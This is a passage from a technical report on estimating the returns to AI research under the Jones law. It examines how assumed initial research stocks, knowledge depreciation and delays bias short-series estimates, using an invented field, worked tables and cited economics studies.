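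| R&D | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| All assets | 1.8 | 1.3 | 20.5 | 13.0 |

The formula can easily produce an estimate 59 times too high. Investment in these buildings grew far more slowly after 1995 than in the preceding decades, and the buildings depreciate by only about 2.6% a year. If investment grows by 3% a year, the formula puts the stock at about 18 years of investment. If investment shrinks by 2% a year, the growth and depreciation rates nearly cancel in the denominator, and the estimate rises to about 150 years of investment.

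The formula does well in the R&D row, but this is only weak support for using it on AI research. The official accounts write off R&D quickly. Only 11% of the 1995 stock was left by 2005, so most of any error in the starting value had disappeared by then. If an analyst assumes that AI research keeps its value, an error in the starting value lasts even longer than it does for buildings, which lose a little value each year.

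The errors carried through to productivity growth, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. The official data give 0.6% a year between 1998 and 2019. The series starting in 1950 and 1980 give 0.6% and 0.7%, while the series starting in 1995 gives 3.0%. An inflated capital stock grows slowly in percentage terms, so productivity appears to account for more of economic growth. An inflated research stock raises r for the same reason. The effect on productivity is reduced because capital has a weight of only about a third in that calculation, but nothing reduces the effect on r.

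Pionnier and colleagues also tried assuming that the ratio of capital to national output is the same in every country. They applied average ratios from 142 countries to the United States. By 2005 the estimated stock of every main type of asset was within 10% of its official value, whichever year the series began. They caution that US ratios happen to be close to the international average, and that estimates might be less accurate for countries further from it. An equivalent for AI would be to use a stock-to-flow ratio from other young fields with complete records, but no one has assembled enough of these records to establish a typical ratio.

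Starting values have also caused disagreements about R&D stocks. BEA compared its 1994 estimates of industry's R&D stock with those of Nadiri and Prucha, which were somewhat higher in 1965 and modestly lower by 1985. BEA thought the initial gap might come from Nadiri and Prucha's starting value, and attributed the slower growth of their stock to a higher depreciation rate, 12% a year. At that rate only about 8% of a starting value remains after twenty years, so the 1985 figures are little help in judging whose starting value was better.

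Surveys that follow individual firms for only a few years are closer to the data available to someone studying AI companies. *Capital stock approximation using firm level panel data* (Mueller, 2008) uses data on German firms that reported their investment but not their capital. Earlier researchers had used recent replacement spending as a stand-in for capital, which implies that a firm has no capital in a year when it replaces nothing. Mueller divided replacement spending by the typical depreciation rate of the firm's industry, added new investment, averaged the result over three years and used that average as the starting value for the perpetual inventory method.

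To test this, Mueller reran an earlier study on the same 6,077 observations. With the earlier measure, changes in a firm's capital had no estimated effect on its output. With the new one, 1% more capital went with 0.11% more output, in line with a study that had direct data on the capital of French and Spanish firms. The figure fell to 0.06% when the starting value came from a single year instead of a three-year average. However, Mueller expects errors in the starting value to persist in short panels, and the new method made little difference to estimates that also compared firms with one another.

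Mueller could infer each industry's capital stock from a flow because official statistics included the rate that links them, the capital's depreciation rate. The Jones law similarly links the research flow to the research stock through a rate, but that rate is harder to find.

### The value the Jones law implies

The algebra of the law has already given the initial stock as A(0)^β / (βθ). The constant θ is unknown, but the law itself supplies it. At the start date,

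initial growth rate of A = θ × A(0)^(−β) × I(0)^λ

Rearranging gives A(0)^β / θ = I(0)^λ / (initial growth rate of A), and dividing both sides by β gives

K(0) = I(0)^λ / (β × initial growth rate of A)

The formula uses nothing from before the start date, so it gives the right stock even if the earlier flow was erratic or the field once followed a different law. For the invented field, with λ = 1 and β = 2/3, it gives 100 / (2/3 × 0.3) = 500.

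The problem is that the formula requires a value for β. When λ is 1, β is 1/r, and the formula becomes r × I(0) divided by the initial growth rate of efficiency. The initial stock is therefore proportional to r, which the analyst is trying to estimate. An analyst who assumed that r was 0.75 would calculate an initial stock of 250, and one who assumed that it was 3 would calculate 1,000. These equal the stocks from two and a half years and ten years of steady work by 100 people.

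Taking r from the ratio of growth rates doesn't help either, because the growth rate of efficiency then cancels, leaving I(0)/g, the balanced-growth formula again.

An analyst can instead guess r, calculate the stock, estimate r from that stock over the whole period and repeat. In the invented field, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.18, then 1.29, then 1.37, and the sequence settles at 1.5. This works because the data are free of error. If the analyst measured the initial growth of efficiency as 33% instead of 30%, the sequence would settle on a stock of 391, and if the measurement were 27%, it would settle on 680.

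A 10% error of that kind would be an excellent result for AI. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, a growth rate of ln(3), or about 1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the current returns, r, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If λ is 1, the stock is then worth about one year of research at the current rate, with a range of 0.4 to 2.3 years across that interval. But the same paper notes that estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten between sources. If growth were a tenth as fast and r were unchanged, the stock would be worth about ten years.

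### Estimating the stock together with r

The analyst can also estimate the initial stock from the data, along with the other unknowns. This is possible in principle because different initial stocks imply different paths for efficiency. The table shows these paths for the three histories of the invented field under the law with λ = 1, with r set separately for each history to reproduce the initial 30% growth.

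| Initial stock | r that fits the initial growth | Efficiency after 2 years | Efficiency after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| 500 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 4.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 1.93 | 6.42 |

The paths are far apart after five years, but after two years the others differ from the middle one by less than 10%, and few measures of AI efficiency are accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

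Even five years of data can be too few if the measurements are rough. With λ fixed, three observations of efficiency are just enough to solve for the stock, r and a constant. In the invented field, exact figures for the start, two and a half years and five years give a stock of 500. If the middle figure is 10% too high, the estimated stock falls to 236, and if it is 10% too low, the estimate rises to about 1,590. The estimated r ranges from about 1 to about 3.5.

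The three points fit perfectly each time, so a good fit does not show that the estimate is right. Erdil and colleagues say at least four observations of efficiency are needed when λ is also unknown, and more when the data contain random error. Joint estimation shows the uncertainty, and in a long series it is clearly better than picking a starting value. In a short series, the analyst will usually need to rule out some values using outside evidence, such as whether the field had existed for three years or thirty.

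### Using early years only to build the stock

An error in the initial stock matters less as new research accumulates. The analyst can therefore add up research from the first year of data but wait some years before comparing the stock with efficiency. Pionnier and colleagues advise against the balanced-growth assumption for buildings, but they allow a possible exception when the perpetual inventory method has run for several decades before anyone uses the results.

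The faster the stock grows, the sooner an error in its starting value becomes small. Suppose the invented field's true initial stock is 500 but the analyst assumes 1,000. The estimated stock is 100% too high at the start, 37% too high after five years and 14% after ten. At the 0.86 growth rate of frontier AI staff, the same error would shrink to 8% in three years.

Setting aside three years of a five-year series leaves only two years to measure r. No observations are lost when research data go back further than efficiency data, as with the headcounts that start in 2014 and the GPT-2 measure that starts in 2019. If the initial stock were set at twice its true value, five years of research growth at the frontier rate would reduce the error to about 1%, but growth at the whole field's slower rate of about 15% would reduce it only to 47%.

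## Depreciation of knowledge and delayed effects

So far, the invented field's research stock has kept the full value of every past researcher-year. Economists who study industrial research rarely assume this. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) describes a collection of 1,464 published estimates of the returns to such research. About 64% of them use a stock that loses 15% of its value each year, and 88% assume that new research takes effect immediately. Analysts of AI usually assume no delay either, but they set the depreciation rate (δ) to zero.

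### What a firm loses and what a field loses

Knowledge does not wear out with use as machines do, but it can stop earning money for its owner. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, define the depreciation of a firm's research as the decline in what it adds to the firm's profit, and attribute the decline to obsolescence and competition. Their definition excludes benefits to other firms.

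Suppose an AI company finds a way to train models with 20% less compute, and its rivals all copy the method within a year. The company has lost its advantage, so by Li and Hall's definition the research has depreciated completely. But every company now trains with 20% less compute, so the field as a whole still has the gain. An estimate of r for the whole field should keep that research in the stock at full value.

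A method can also fall out of use because a better one replaces it. Bitzer and Stephan (2002), in *A Schumpeter-inspired Approach to the Construction of R&D Capital Stocks*, argue that knowledge becomes obsolete only when new knowledge replaces it. They object to a constant depreciation rate because it would keep shrinking the stock even if all research stopped, eventually returning humanity to the stone age.

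Displacement alone need not change r. If each new researcher-year immediately makes half a researcher-year of older work redundant, the stock is always half of all the research ever done. It doubles whenever the total doubles, so ignoring displacement gives the same r. Depreciation changes r only if old research loses value on some other schedule, such as a fixed percentage a year.

### Why δ is usually zero for algorithms

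The Jones law has no term for forgetting, and Erdil and colleagues integrate it without adding one. This suits an efficiency measure with a fixed target, such as the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error. Anyone trying to match it today can use the best recipe found so far, however old. The compute needed can't rise unless people lose the recipe, which papers and code make unlikely.

Adding depreciation to the law shows how strong an assumption it is. If the stock loses a share δ each year, it changes at the rate I^λ − δK. Efficiency still follows A^β = βθK, and the same algebra as before gives

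growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ − δ/β

In the invented field, β is 2/3 when λ is 1. With a depreciation rate δ of 15%, efficiency would fall by 22.5% a year if all research stopped. It is hard to believe that the compute needed to match GPT-2 would rise just because research had stopped.

Depreciation is easier to believe for companies that keep training larger models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that algorithms that work well for GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4, so some algorithmic quality probably depreciates as companies scale up. It says a depreciation term could capture this, but its model does not include one. There is some evidence that a method's value depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold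 a year at the frontier. These figures don't show whether older gains disappeared as models grew, which a positive δ would require.

Changes of architecture are another possible reason for a positive depreciation rate. Before 2017, many researchers worked on recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time, and some of that work was of little use once the field moved to transformers. But this loss happens once, at the switch, and a constant rate would spread it over years in which nothing became obsolete. It is better to write off part of the stock at the switch or to start the series there.

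Staff turnover matters more for a single company than for the field. Researchers who leave take unwritten know-how with them, and their old employer may have to rediscover it. If they join a competitor, the field still has it.

Depreciation is much less controversial for computing hardware than for knowledge, because chips fail and newer ones outperform them. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses the perpetual inventory method, with depreciation, to build a stock of computing power for AI. Chips supply part of each year's research flow, so their depreciation rate is not evidence of how long the resulting ideas last.

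A depreciation rate of zero therefore seems the better default for a stock that covers the whole field and an efficiency measure with a fixed target. A positive rate is easier to defend for one company's stock, or for efficiency at the frontier.

### Steady growth hides the rate

Under balanced growth, the depreciation rate δ does not affect r. The stock equals the flow divided by g + δ, so both grow at g whatever δ is. In the invented field, the stock at the start date is 500 researcher-years with no depreciation, 286 with δ at 15% and 200 with δ at 30%. Five years later, the stocks are 1,359, 777 and 544. All three have grown at 20% a year, and each gives an r of 1.5.

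This works only if the analyst recalculates the initial stock along with δ. If the analyst applied 15% depreciation but left the initial stock at 500 researcher-years, the stock would at first grow only 5% a year, because the field would add 100 researcher-years and lose 75 to depreciation. The estimated r over five years would be 2.66.

The initial stock already matters less as new research accumulates, and depreciation speeds this up. After T years of balanced growth, the stock has grown by a factor of e^(gT), while the surviving part of the initial stock has shrunk by a factor of e^(−δT). The share of the final stock that still comes from the initial one is therefore

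e^(−(g + δ)T)

The table gives this share for the invented field.

| Years of data | No depreciation | δ = 15% | δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 70% | 61% |
| 3 | 55% | 35% | 22% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% | 8% |
| 10 | 14% | 3% | 1% |

At 15% depreciation, the initial stock's share after five years is less than half what it would be without depreciation. Depreciation reduces that share much less in the first observations, which affect the slope as much as the last ones do in a short series. At the 0.86 growth rate of frontier AI staff, the choice of depreciation rate makes little difference, since 15% depreciation only lowers the share after three years from 8% to 5%.

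### When research speeds up or slows down

Now suppose that growth in the invented field's research flow jumps from 20% to 60% a year and stays there for three years. Efficiency rises about 4.5-fold over those years, an increase of 1.5 in its natural logarithm. Each version of the stock starts from its balanced-growth value.

With no depreciation, the stock goes from 500 to 1,342 researcher-years. Its logarithm rises by 0.99, so r is 1.5/0.99, or 1.52. With 30% depreciation, the stock goes from 200 to 708 and its logarithm rises by 1.26, so r is 1.19. With 15% depreciation, r is 1.30. All three estimates use the same research and efficiency data.

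The estimate falls because a stock that depreciates quickly consists mostly of recent research, so it responds faster to the hiring boom. The flow grows sixfold over the three years, a rise of 1.8 in its logarithm. As δ increases, the stock follows the flow more closely, and r approaches 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of the flow therefore amounts to assuming that research loses its value almost at once. In this example, r drops below 1 when the field loses about 60% of its stock each year.

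The effect reverses when research slows down. If the field instead froze hiring at 100 people for three years and efficiency doubled, r would be about 1.5 with no depreciation and 2.1 with δ at 30%, because the stock would grow by 60% without depreciation but only 40% with it.

Frontier AI companies have had something closer to a hiring boom. In a series that covers both the earlier, slower growth and the recent boom, a positive depreciation rate δ would probably lower the estimated returns.

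### How economists estimate the rate

Estimates of δ for other industries vary widely, which makes it hard to borrow one for AI research. Li and Hall give two reasons why δ is hard to measure. Firms mostly develop knowledge for their own use, so it seldom has a market price. Research spending also changes so smoothly that analysts need strong assumptions to separate the depreciation rate from the returns. The invented field also has this second problem, since with steady growth every value of δ fits equally well.

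In their own method, Li and Hall assume that firms spend on research until one more dollar would bring in only a dollar of expected future profit, allowing for the cost of capital. The profit begins after a two-year delay and then shrinks by δ each year. Given an industry's sales, its research spending and an assumed 8.9% rate of return, they solve for the δ that would have made the observed spending the most profitable choice. They apply this to ten US industries between 1987 and 2007, and use a second estimation method to guard against shocks that affect sales and research at the same time.

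| Industry | Main estimate of δ | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| Software | 30.8% | 33.5% |
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 36.3% | 27.8% |
| Computer system design | 48.9% | 25.1% |
| Motor vehicles | 73.3% | 33.1% |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of return. US carmakers had poor returns in this period, and when Li and Hall assume 1% instead of 8.9%, their estimate for motor vehicles falls from 73.3% to 11.9%. Another table in the paper gives 40.0% for software with the same stated delay and rate of return, so the software figure is less precise than its standard error of half a percentage point suggests.

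Two earlier methods, which Hall had applied to the same US firms, did no better. The first, based on the firms' output, gave depreciation rates between −2% and −11%, which would mean that research gains value with age. The second, based on the firms' stock-market value, gave rates between 15% and 36%.

Surveying firms has not settled how quickly research depreciates. Britain's Office for National Statistics asked companies how long their research stays useful, and the median answer was six years. But when the same person answered twice for the same company, the two answers differed by 3.9 years on average. The office adopted a depreciation rate of 16% for every industry.

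Using the software rate for AI would have a large effect on r, since it is close to the 30% that lowered r from 1.52 to 1.19 in the hiring boom. But the rate measures how fast software companies lose profits, which can happen while the methods they developed are still widely used. Li and Hall also found that the software rate declined from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, which they attribute to the stable platform that Intel processors and Microsoft Windows gave developers. If AI research depreciates in the same way, its rate may have fallen after the field settled on transformers.

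Bitzer and Stephan replace the constant rate with a displacement rate. In their model, new research counts fully at first and displaces older knowledge after a delay, which they set at two years. Using data on nine manufacturing sectors in 12 countries from 1975 to 1997, they estimate that 93.8% of new knowledge replaces old knowledge and 6.2% is fundamentally new. The stock therefore counts the last two years of research in full and earlier research at 6.2% of its original value. If research stopped, the stock would settle at 6.2% of all past research instead of falling to zero.

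For the invented field's hiring boom, this stock gives an r of 1.08, lower than the perpetual inventory method gives even when δ is 30%. The difference from 1.52 comes entirely from the two-year delay. If displacement were immediate, the stock would be a fixed 6.2% of the total and r would be 1.52 again. Bitzer and Stephan report more sensible and robust results with their method than with the perpetual inventory method. But their results changed little between displacement rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, or between depreciation rates of 5% and 20% in the older method. Data on industrial output therefore do not seem to determine either rate, and they would reflect the commercial life of research more than the life of an algorithm.

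### Research that takes years to matter

The delays can be long in agricultural research. Plant breeders need years to develop a new variety, and farmers take years to adopt it. Later, pests evolve to overcome its resistance or a better variety replaces it. Agricultural economists therefore give each year's research a weight that starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines. Alston and Pardey describe two standard patterns, one lasting 35 years and the other 50.

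Bloom and colleagues divide productivity growth by the number of researchers and conclude that ideas are getting harder to find. Alston and Pardey object that this treats research as having an immediate and permanent effect. In their model, productivity depends on a stock of knowledge that goes out of use. If research spending stayed constant, all of it would eventually go on replacing lost knowledge, and productivity would stop growing. Steady growth would therefore require rising research spending even if researchers were as productive as ever.

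Their best evidence comes from US wheat. The number of scientists breeding wheat has stayed at around 200 since the early 1970s, while the number of new varieties rose from 20–30 a year between 1985 and 2004 to about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Relative to a research stock that allows for long delays between research and its effects, the output of new varieties has not fallen in the past 20 to 30 years.

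This evidence is only partly relevant to r, which counts doublings of efficiency, not new ideas. Wheat yields have grown by a roughly constant amount each year, so their percentage growth has slowed, and Alston and Pardey accept that productivity growth per unit of research effort has fallen. They would object much less to the claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their point about timing is more useful for estimating r.

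*R&D lags in economic models* (Wang, Alston and Pardey, 2025) tests the competing patterns on long-run US farm data and rejects those that dominate studies of industry and economic growth in favour of a 50-year pattern. An earlier version by Wang and colleagues estimates that 1% more research stock raises farm productivity by 0.28%. Alston and Pardey report that most of the patterns tested gave similar figures, even though they imply very different histories. The exception, the pattern closest to the one Bloom and colleagues use, implied that more research lowers productivity. The others would be expected to give similar figures if farm research grew fairly steadily, because a delay, like depreciation, leaves r unchanged under balanced growth.

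A delay affects the estimated r when growth speeds up or slows down. The table uses the invented field's three-year hiring boom again and shows the estimated r when research takes zero, one or two years to affect efficiency.

| Depreciation rate | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.52 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| 15% | 1.30 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 30% | 1.19 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

With a one-year delay, only two of the three boom years have affected efficiency by the end of the period. The same gains then come from less research, so r rises. Depreciation lowers r, so including only one of the two adjustments could give a less accurate estimate than ignoring both. For example, if the correct figures were a one-year delay and 30% depreciation, r would be 1.60. Ignoring both would give 1.52, while including only depreciation would give 1.19.

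A delay also makes unrecorded past research more important. Suppose the invented field has five years of data on research and efficiency, no depreciation and a two-year delay. Efficiency in the first two years depends entirely on research from before the data begin. In year 5, 55% of the stock that affects efficiency still predates the data, compared with 37% without a delay. The last two years of research data cannot be used until efficiency data for later years are available.

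No one has measured the delay for AI research well enough to choose among these columns. Li and Hall cite a 2010 survey of 6,381 US firms in which the average delay was 1.94 years across all industries and four years for pharmaceuticals. The typical delay for algorithms is probably shorter, since a company can test a new training method in weeks and use it in its next model. Some delays are much longer, such as the one between backpropagation and AlexNet.

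Even a short delay matters when research grows at the frontier rate, because the research flow six months ago was only 65% of today's. The recent surge in research done by AI systems makes timing even more important. If an analyst added that research to the 2026 flow and assumed it had an immediate effect, measured research could jump before efficiency had time to respond, and the analyst would then underestimate r.

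## How a wrong starting value biases returns in a short series

Over its five years of data, the invented field's efficiency rose 4.48-fold, or 2.16 doublings, while its staff did 859 researcher-years of work. To estimate r, an analyst also needs to know how many times the research stock doubled, which depends on the initial stock. The table gives estimates of r for four initial stocks. Each uses only the first and last observations and assumes λ = 1 and no depreciation.

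| Assumed initial stock | Stock after five years | Doublings of the stock | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,109 | 2.15 | 1.01 |
| 500 (true value) | 1,359 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,859 | 0.89 | 2.42 |
| 2,000 | 2,859 | 0.52 | 4.20 |

Every row uses the same research and efficiency data. If the assumed starting stock is too small, 859 new researcher-years look like a large expansion. The stock seems to double more often than it did, so each doubling seems to have achieved less and r comes out too low. If the assumed stock is too large, the same researcher-years look like a small expansion, and r comes out too high.

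The estimated r approaches zero as the assumed initial stock does, and it grows without bound as the stock grows, so an analyst who is free to pick the initial stock can get any positive r from these data. Any initial stock below about 247 researcher-years, or two and a half years of work at the starting rate, puts r below 1 and leads to a forecast of slowing progress.

Halving the stock lowers r by a third, but doubling it raises r by 61%. An analyst who thought both errors equally likely and averaged the two estimates would get 1.71, which is too high.

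Economists who study business investment have the same problem with machinery and buildings. They can rarely measure the initial stock accurately, and Stevens (1989) showed in *A Substitute for the Capital Stock Variable in Investment Functions* that errors in it can often severely bias their estimated coefficients.

### A formula for the bias

Let g be the growth rate of the research flow and T the number of years of data. Suppose the field is in balanced growth, so its true initial stock is I(0)/g, and the analyst assumes a stock κ times as large. In the invented field, κ = 2 if the analyst assumes a stock of 1,000.

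The research done during the data period is (I(0)/g) × (e^(gT) − 1). Dividing it by the assumed initial stock, κ × I(0)/g, shows that the analyst's stock grows by a factor of

1 + (e^(gT) − 1)/κ

Efficiency grows at the rate r × g, so its logarithm rises by r × gT. The estimated r is that rise divided by the rise in the logarithm of the stock, and dividing again by the true r gives

estimated r / true r = gT / ln(1 + (e^(gT) − 1)/κ)

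When κ is 1, the logarithm on the right equals gT and the ratio is 1. For the invented field, gT is 1, so doubling the starting stock gives a ratio of 1/ln(1.859), or 1.61, which matches the table.

The formula uses the number of years T only in the product gT, so a series is short if the research flow doubles only a few times during it, however many years it covers. US research employment grew 2.1% a year from 1968 to 2019 by the count of Growiec and colleagues, so it doubled about one and a half times in 51 years. The invented field's research flow doubled almost as many times in five years. If research keeps its value, setting the initial stock at twice its true value would bias an r estimated from those 51 years of US data by about 60%.

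The next table gives the estimate as a percentage of the true r, and the time the doublings take at the invented field's growth rate and at the 0.86 growth rate of frontier AI staff.

| Doublings of the flow in the data | Years at a rate of 0.2 | Years at a rate of 0.86 | Estimate if the stock is half its true value | Estimate if the stock is twice its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 63% | 171% |
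| 2 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 71% | 151% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 77% | 138% |
| 5 | 17.3 | 4.0 | 84% | 124% |
| 10 | 34.7 | 8.1 | 91% | 111% |

In a very short series the ratio is close to κ, so doubling the starting stock doubles r. This is why the three histories of the invented field that shared the same initial growth had r values of 0.75, 1.5 and 3. In a long series the ratio is close to D/(D − log₂κ), where D is the number of doublings. If the starting stock is twice its true value, the ratio is about D/(D − 1), so r is about 11% too high after ten doublings and 10% too high after eleven, which take 38 years in the invented field.

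The error in r therefore fades much more slowly than the error in the stock. If an analyst starts the invented field at 1,000 researcher-years instead of 500, the stock is only 14% too large after ten years. But the r estimated over those ten years is still 39% too high, because the estimate depends on the change from the first year, when the stock was twice its true size.

If research work is duplicated (λ below 1), λg replaces g in the formula, so the stock doubles fewer times over the same period. With λ at 0.6, the invented field's stock doubles 0.87 times in five years instead of 1.44, and assuming twice the true starting stock raises the estimate of r by 74%.

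### When the count starts from zero

An analyst who ignores earlier research starts with a stock of zero, which has no logarithm, so the estimate has to begin at the end of year 1, when the analyst's count is 111 researcher-years. From then until year 5, the count rises 7.8-fold and efficiency 3.3-fold, which gives an r of about 0.59. The true value is 1.5, so the analyst would forecast slowing progress for a field whose returns are well above the threshold.

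More frequent data make the estimate worse here, though they would normally improve it. With quarterly data the analyst could begin after three months, when the count is only 26 researcher-years, and r would fall to 0.41. With monthly data it would fall to 0.32. The research is the same in each case, but the first usable count is smaller, so the stock appears to grow more.

Twenty years of data raise the estimate only to about 1.04, because the tiny count at the end of year 1 is still one of the two end points. Using the first ten years only for building the stock reduces the bias much more. By year 10 the count is 14% below the true stock, and the second ten years give an r of about 1.41. This also helps when the initial stock is too large. An initial stock of 1,000 gives an r of 1.80 over the full twenty years and 1.59 over the last ten.

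Starting the estimate later in the five-year series still leaves r below 1. It is 0.81 if the analyst begins at the end of year 3 and 0.89 if the analyst uses only the last year.

Discarding years also makes r more sensitive to measurement errors. Over the last ten years of the twenty-year series, efficiency rises twentyfold, so a 10% error in the final observation changes r by about 3%. Over the last year of the five-year series, efficiency rises by only 35%, and the same error changes r by about a third.

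### Why the data seldom reveal the mistake

A wrong initial stock would be easy to detect if its curve plainly missed the observations between the first and last. The table shows how well each assumed stock fits the invented field when r is set to match the first and last observations. True efficiency after two and a half years is 2.12.

| Assumed initial stock | Fitted efficiency after 2.5 years | Error | Fitted growth rate of efficiency, start to end | R² of a straight line |
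|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.31 | 9% too high | 40% falling to 25% | 0.995 |
| 500 | 2.12 | none | 30% throughout | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 7% too low | 24% rising to 35% | 0.997 |
| 2,000 | 1.88 | 11% too low | 21% rising to 40% | 0.991 |

A small starting stock makes efficiency grow quickly at first and then slow down, because each researcher-year adds a smaller proportion to the stock as it grows. A large starting stock has the opposite effect. Growth rates differ a good deal between the curves, but every curve starts and finishes at the same points, so the levels in between stay close. This is also why a 10% error in one middle observation could move the jointly estimated stock so far.

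Suppose a field had the same research flow as the invented field, but its efficiency tripled each year in the first half of the data. An initial stock of 500 implies that efficiency keeps tripling each year in the second half. A stock of 250 implies growth of about 2.4-fold a year, and a stock of 1,000 implies about 3.8-fold. To choose between these starting values, an analyst would need measurements of AI progress precise enough to tell these rates apart.

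Current estimates are much rougher than that. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that pretraining efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7-fold growth a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite later estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole training process. The measurement of algorithmic progress is one of two key uncertainties in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

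These intervals describe the average rate. An error in that rate would tilt the whole efficiency curve without bending it, so in principle an analyst could still see the bend with a poor estimate of the average. But that would require one consistent measure across the whole period, with errors of only a few percent in each observation. Using one source for the early years and another for the later ones could easily create a bend larger than the one that distinguishes a stock of 250 from a stock of 1,000.

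A longer series makes the bend easier to see, but it also shrinks the error in r caused by a wrong starting stock. With ten years of data from the invented field, the curves for starting stocks of 250 and 1,000 miss the middle observation by 23% and 18% and give r values of 1.01 and 2.42. With twenty years, they miss it by 43% and 34% and give r values of 1.28 and 1.80.

The R² in the table is the share of the variation in log efficiency that a straight line on the log stock accounts for. It is at least 0.99 for every stock. Even the count that starts from zero, which gives an r below 0.6, has an R² of 0.97. Efficiency and any running total of research both rise every year, so over a short period almost any such total will track efficiency closely. Measurement error affects R² more than the choice of stock does. Random errors of 10% in the efficiency figures would lower R² to about 0.975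 on average, even with the correct stock, while a stock four times too large lowers it only to 0.991.

When two series rise together, another common warning of a spurious relationship is a Durbin–Watson statistic below R². The statistic approaches zero when a line's errors come in long runs of the same sign. Lafond and colleagues found values below R² for about half of their experience curves when they regressed log cost directly on log cumulative production. The check would not have helped in the invented field, where six yearly observations give a statistic of about 1.1, above R², for initial stocks of both 250 and 1,000.

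It can be hard to show that the research series matters at all, let alone which stock is right. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and compared it with a version in which λ is zero, so that research has no effect. Even with 66 yearly changes, they could not reject that version at the usual 5% level. They also fitted the law to several software fields, each with only one measured efficiency gain, and they warn that with so little data it is hard to tell whether the model itself is valid. The case for using the Jones law on a short series therefore rests mainly on theory and on evidence from other fields.

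### What a steady trend can justify

A defender of the balanced-growth value could reply that the bias is not a problem if progress has been steady. Cunningham and colleagues make a version of this argument for the ratio of growth rates, which gives the same r as a stock that starts at I(0)/g. Under the Jones law, the ratio is exactly right if efficiency grows at a constant rate, and nearly right if the growth rate is nearly constant.

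If flow and efficiency both grow at exactly constant rates, even for a short time, only one initial stock is consistent with the law, I(0)/g. The earlier research must equal 1/g years of work at the starting rate, which is five years in the invented field, but the flow need not have grown at the rate g in every earlier year. A hundred people working for five years before the data begin would meet this condition as well as unbroken growth of 20% a year would.

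But the growth rate has to be very nearly constant, and the efficiency data are rarely good enough to show that it is. Suppose the invented field's research flow grew 5% a year before the data begin and 20% a year afterward. Its initial stock would be 2,000 researcher-years. With a true r of 1.5, efficiency would rise 1.71-fold in five years. An analyst who saw steady 20% growth in research and assumed the balanced-growth value of 500 would estimate an r of 0.54. The only sign of the mistake in the efficiency data would be a middle observation 4% below the steady trend.

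The defender therefore needs evidence about the years before the data. If the research flow grew steadily for long enough, the stock would approach its balanced-growth value whatever had happened earlier, and each doubling of the flow would halve the remaining gap. Three doublings would reduce a twofold excess to 13%, and the error in r over the next five years of the invented field would be about 8%. At that field's growth rate, three doublings take a little over ten years, so the steady trend has to extend back about a decade before the first observation the analyst uses. The evidence for the trend has to come from the research flow, because efficiency data show it poorly.

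*The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2009) used the balanced-growth value to estimate experience curves for 34 US industries, and took each industry's growth rate from its first seven years of data. A recession or boom in those years would distort the starting total. If an industry normally grew 3% a year but grew only 1.5% a year in that period, its starting total would be twice what it should be, and the estimated exponent would still be more than 40% too high with sixty years of data.

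Only four of the 34 estimated exponents fell between 0 and 0.5, the range Nordhaus considers plausible. The median was 1.16 and the highest was 10.1. Nordhaus attributes the implausible estimates mainly to progress that would have happened without any learning, which the experience curve includes in the effect of cumulative output. The starting totals may also have contributed, but the study doesn't separate the two effects.

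The balanced-growth starting value seems to have failed for the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues measured research flow by the number of tests per day on the project's shared testing platform, which grew 23% a year, while efficiency grew 55% a year. The ratio of these growth rates, which is the balanced-growth estimate of r, is 2.4. Fitting the Jones law to 255 observations of efficiency gave an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The fitted exponents and the average growth of efficiency imply an initial stock worth roughly four years of research at the starting rate, while the balanced-growth formula, with the same λ, implies about eleven years. The larger stock goes with the larger r, as the formula for the bias predicts, and the two estimates of r fall on opposite sides of 1.

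Cunningham and colleagues never build a research stock for AI, but the growth ratio they use implies a starting value for one. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. When λ is 1, this ratio is right only if all the research before the start date was worth 1/ln(3) years of work at the starting rate, or about eleven months. That is plausible only if research effort had already been roughly tripling each year for some time. If earlier research was worth more, the true r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring r away from balanced growth as future work.

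## Estimating returns without stating an initial stock

Many published estimates of r are reported without an initial stock, because their formulas contain only growth rates or changes in efficiency. Under the Jones law, however, the initial stock equals I(0)^λ / (β × initial growth rate of A), so any estimate of λ and β implies a value for it once the path of efficiency is known. Calculating that value is a quick way to check whether the estimate is believable.

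### Dividing the growth rates

The growth-ratio method divides the growth rate of efficiency by g, the growth rate of research flow. It needs only these two numbers, which explains its appeal for AI. It implicitly assumes the balanced-growth starting stock, which equals 1/(λ × g) years of research at the starting rate.

The ratio can go badly wrong when growth is only slightly unsteady. Let a be the rate at which the growth rate of efficiency is itself growing. The Jones law gives

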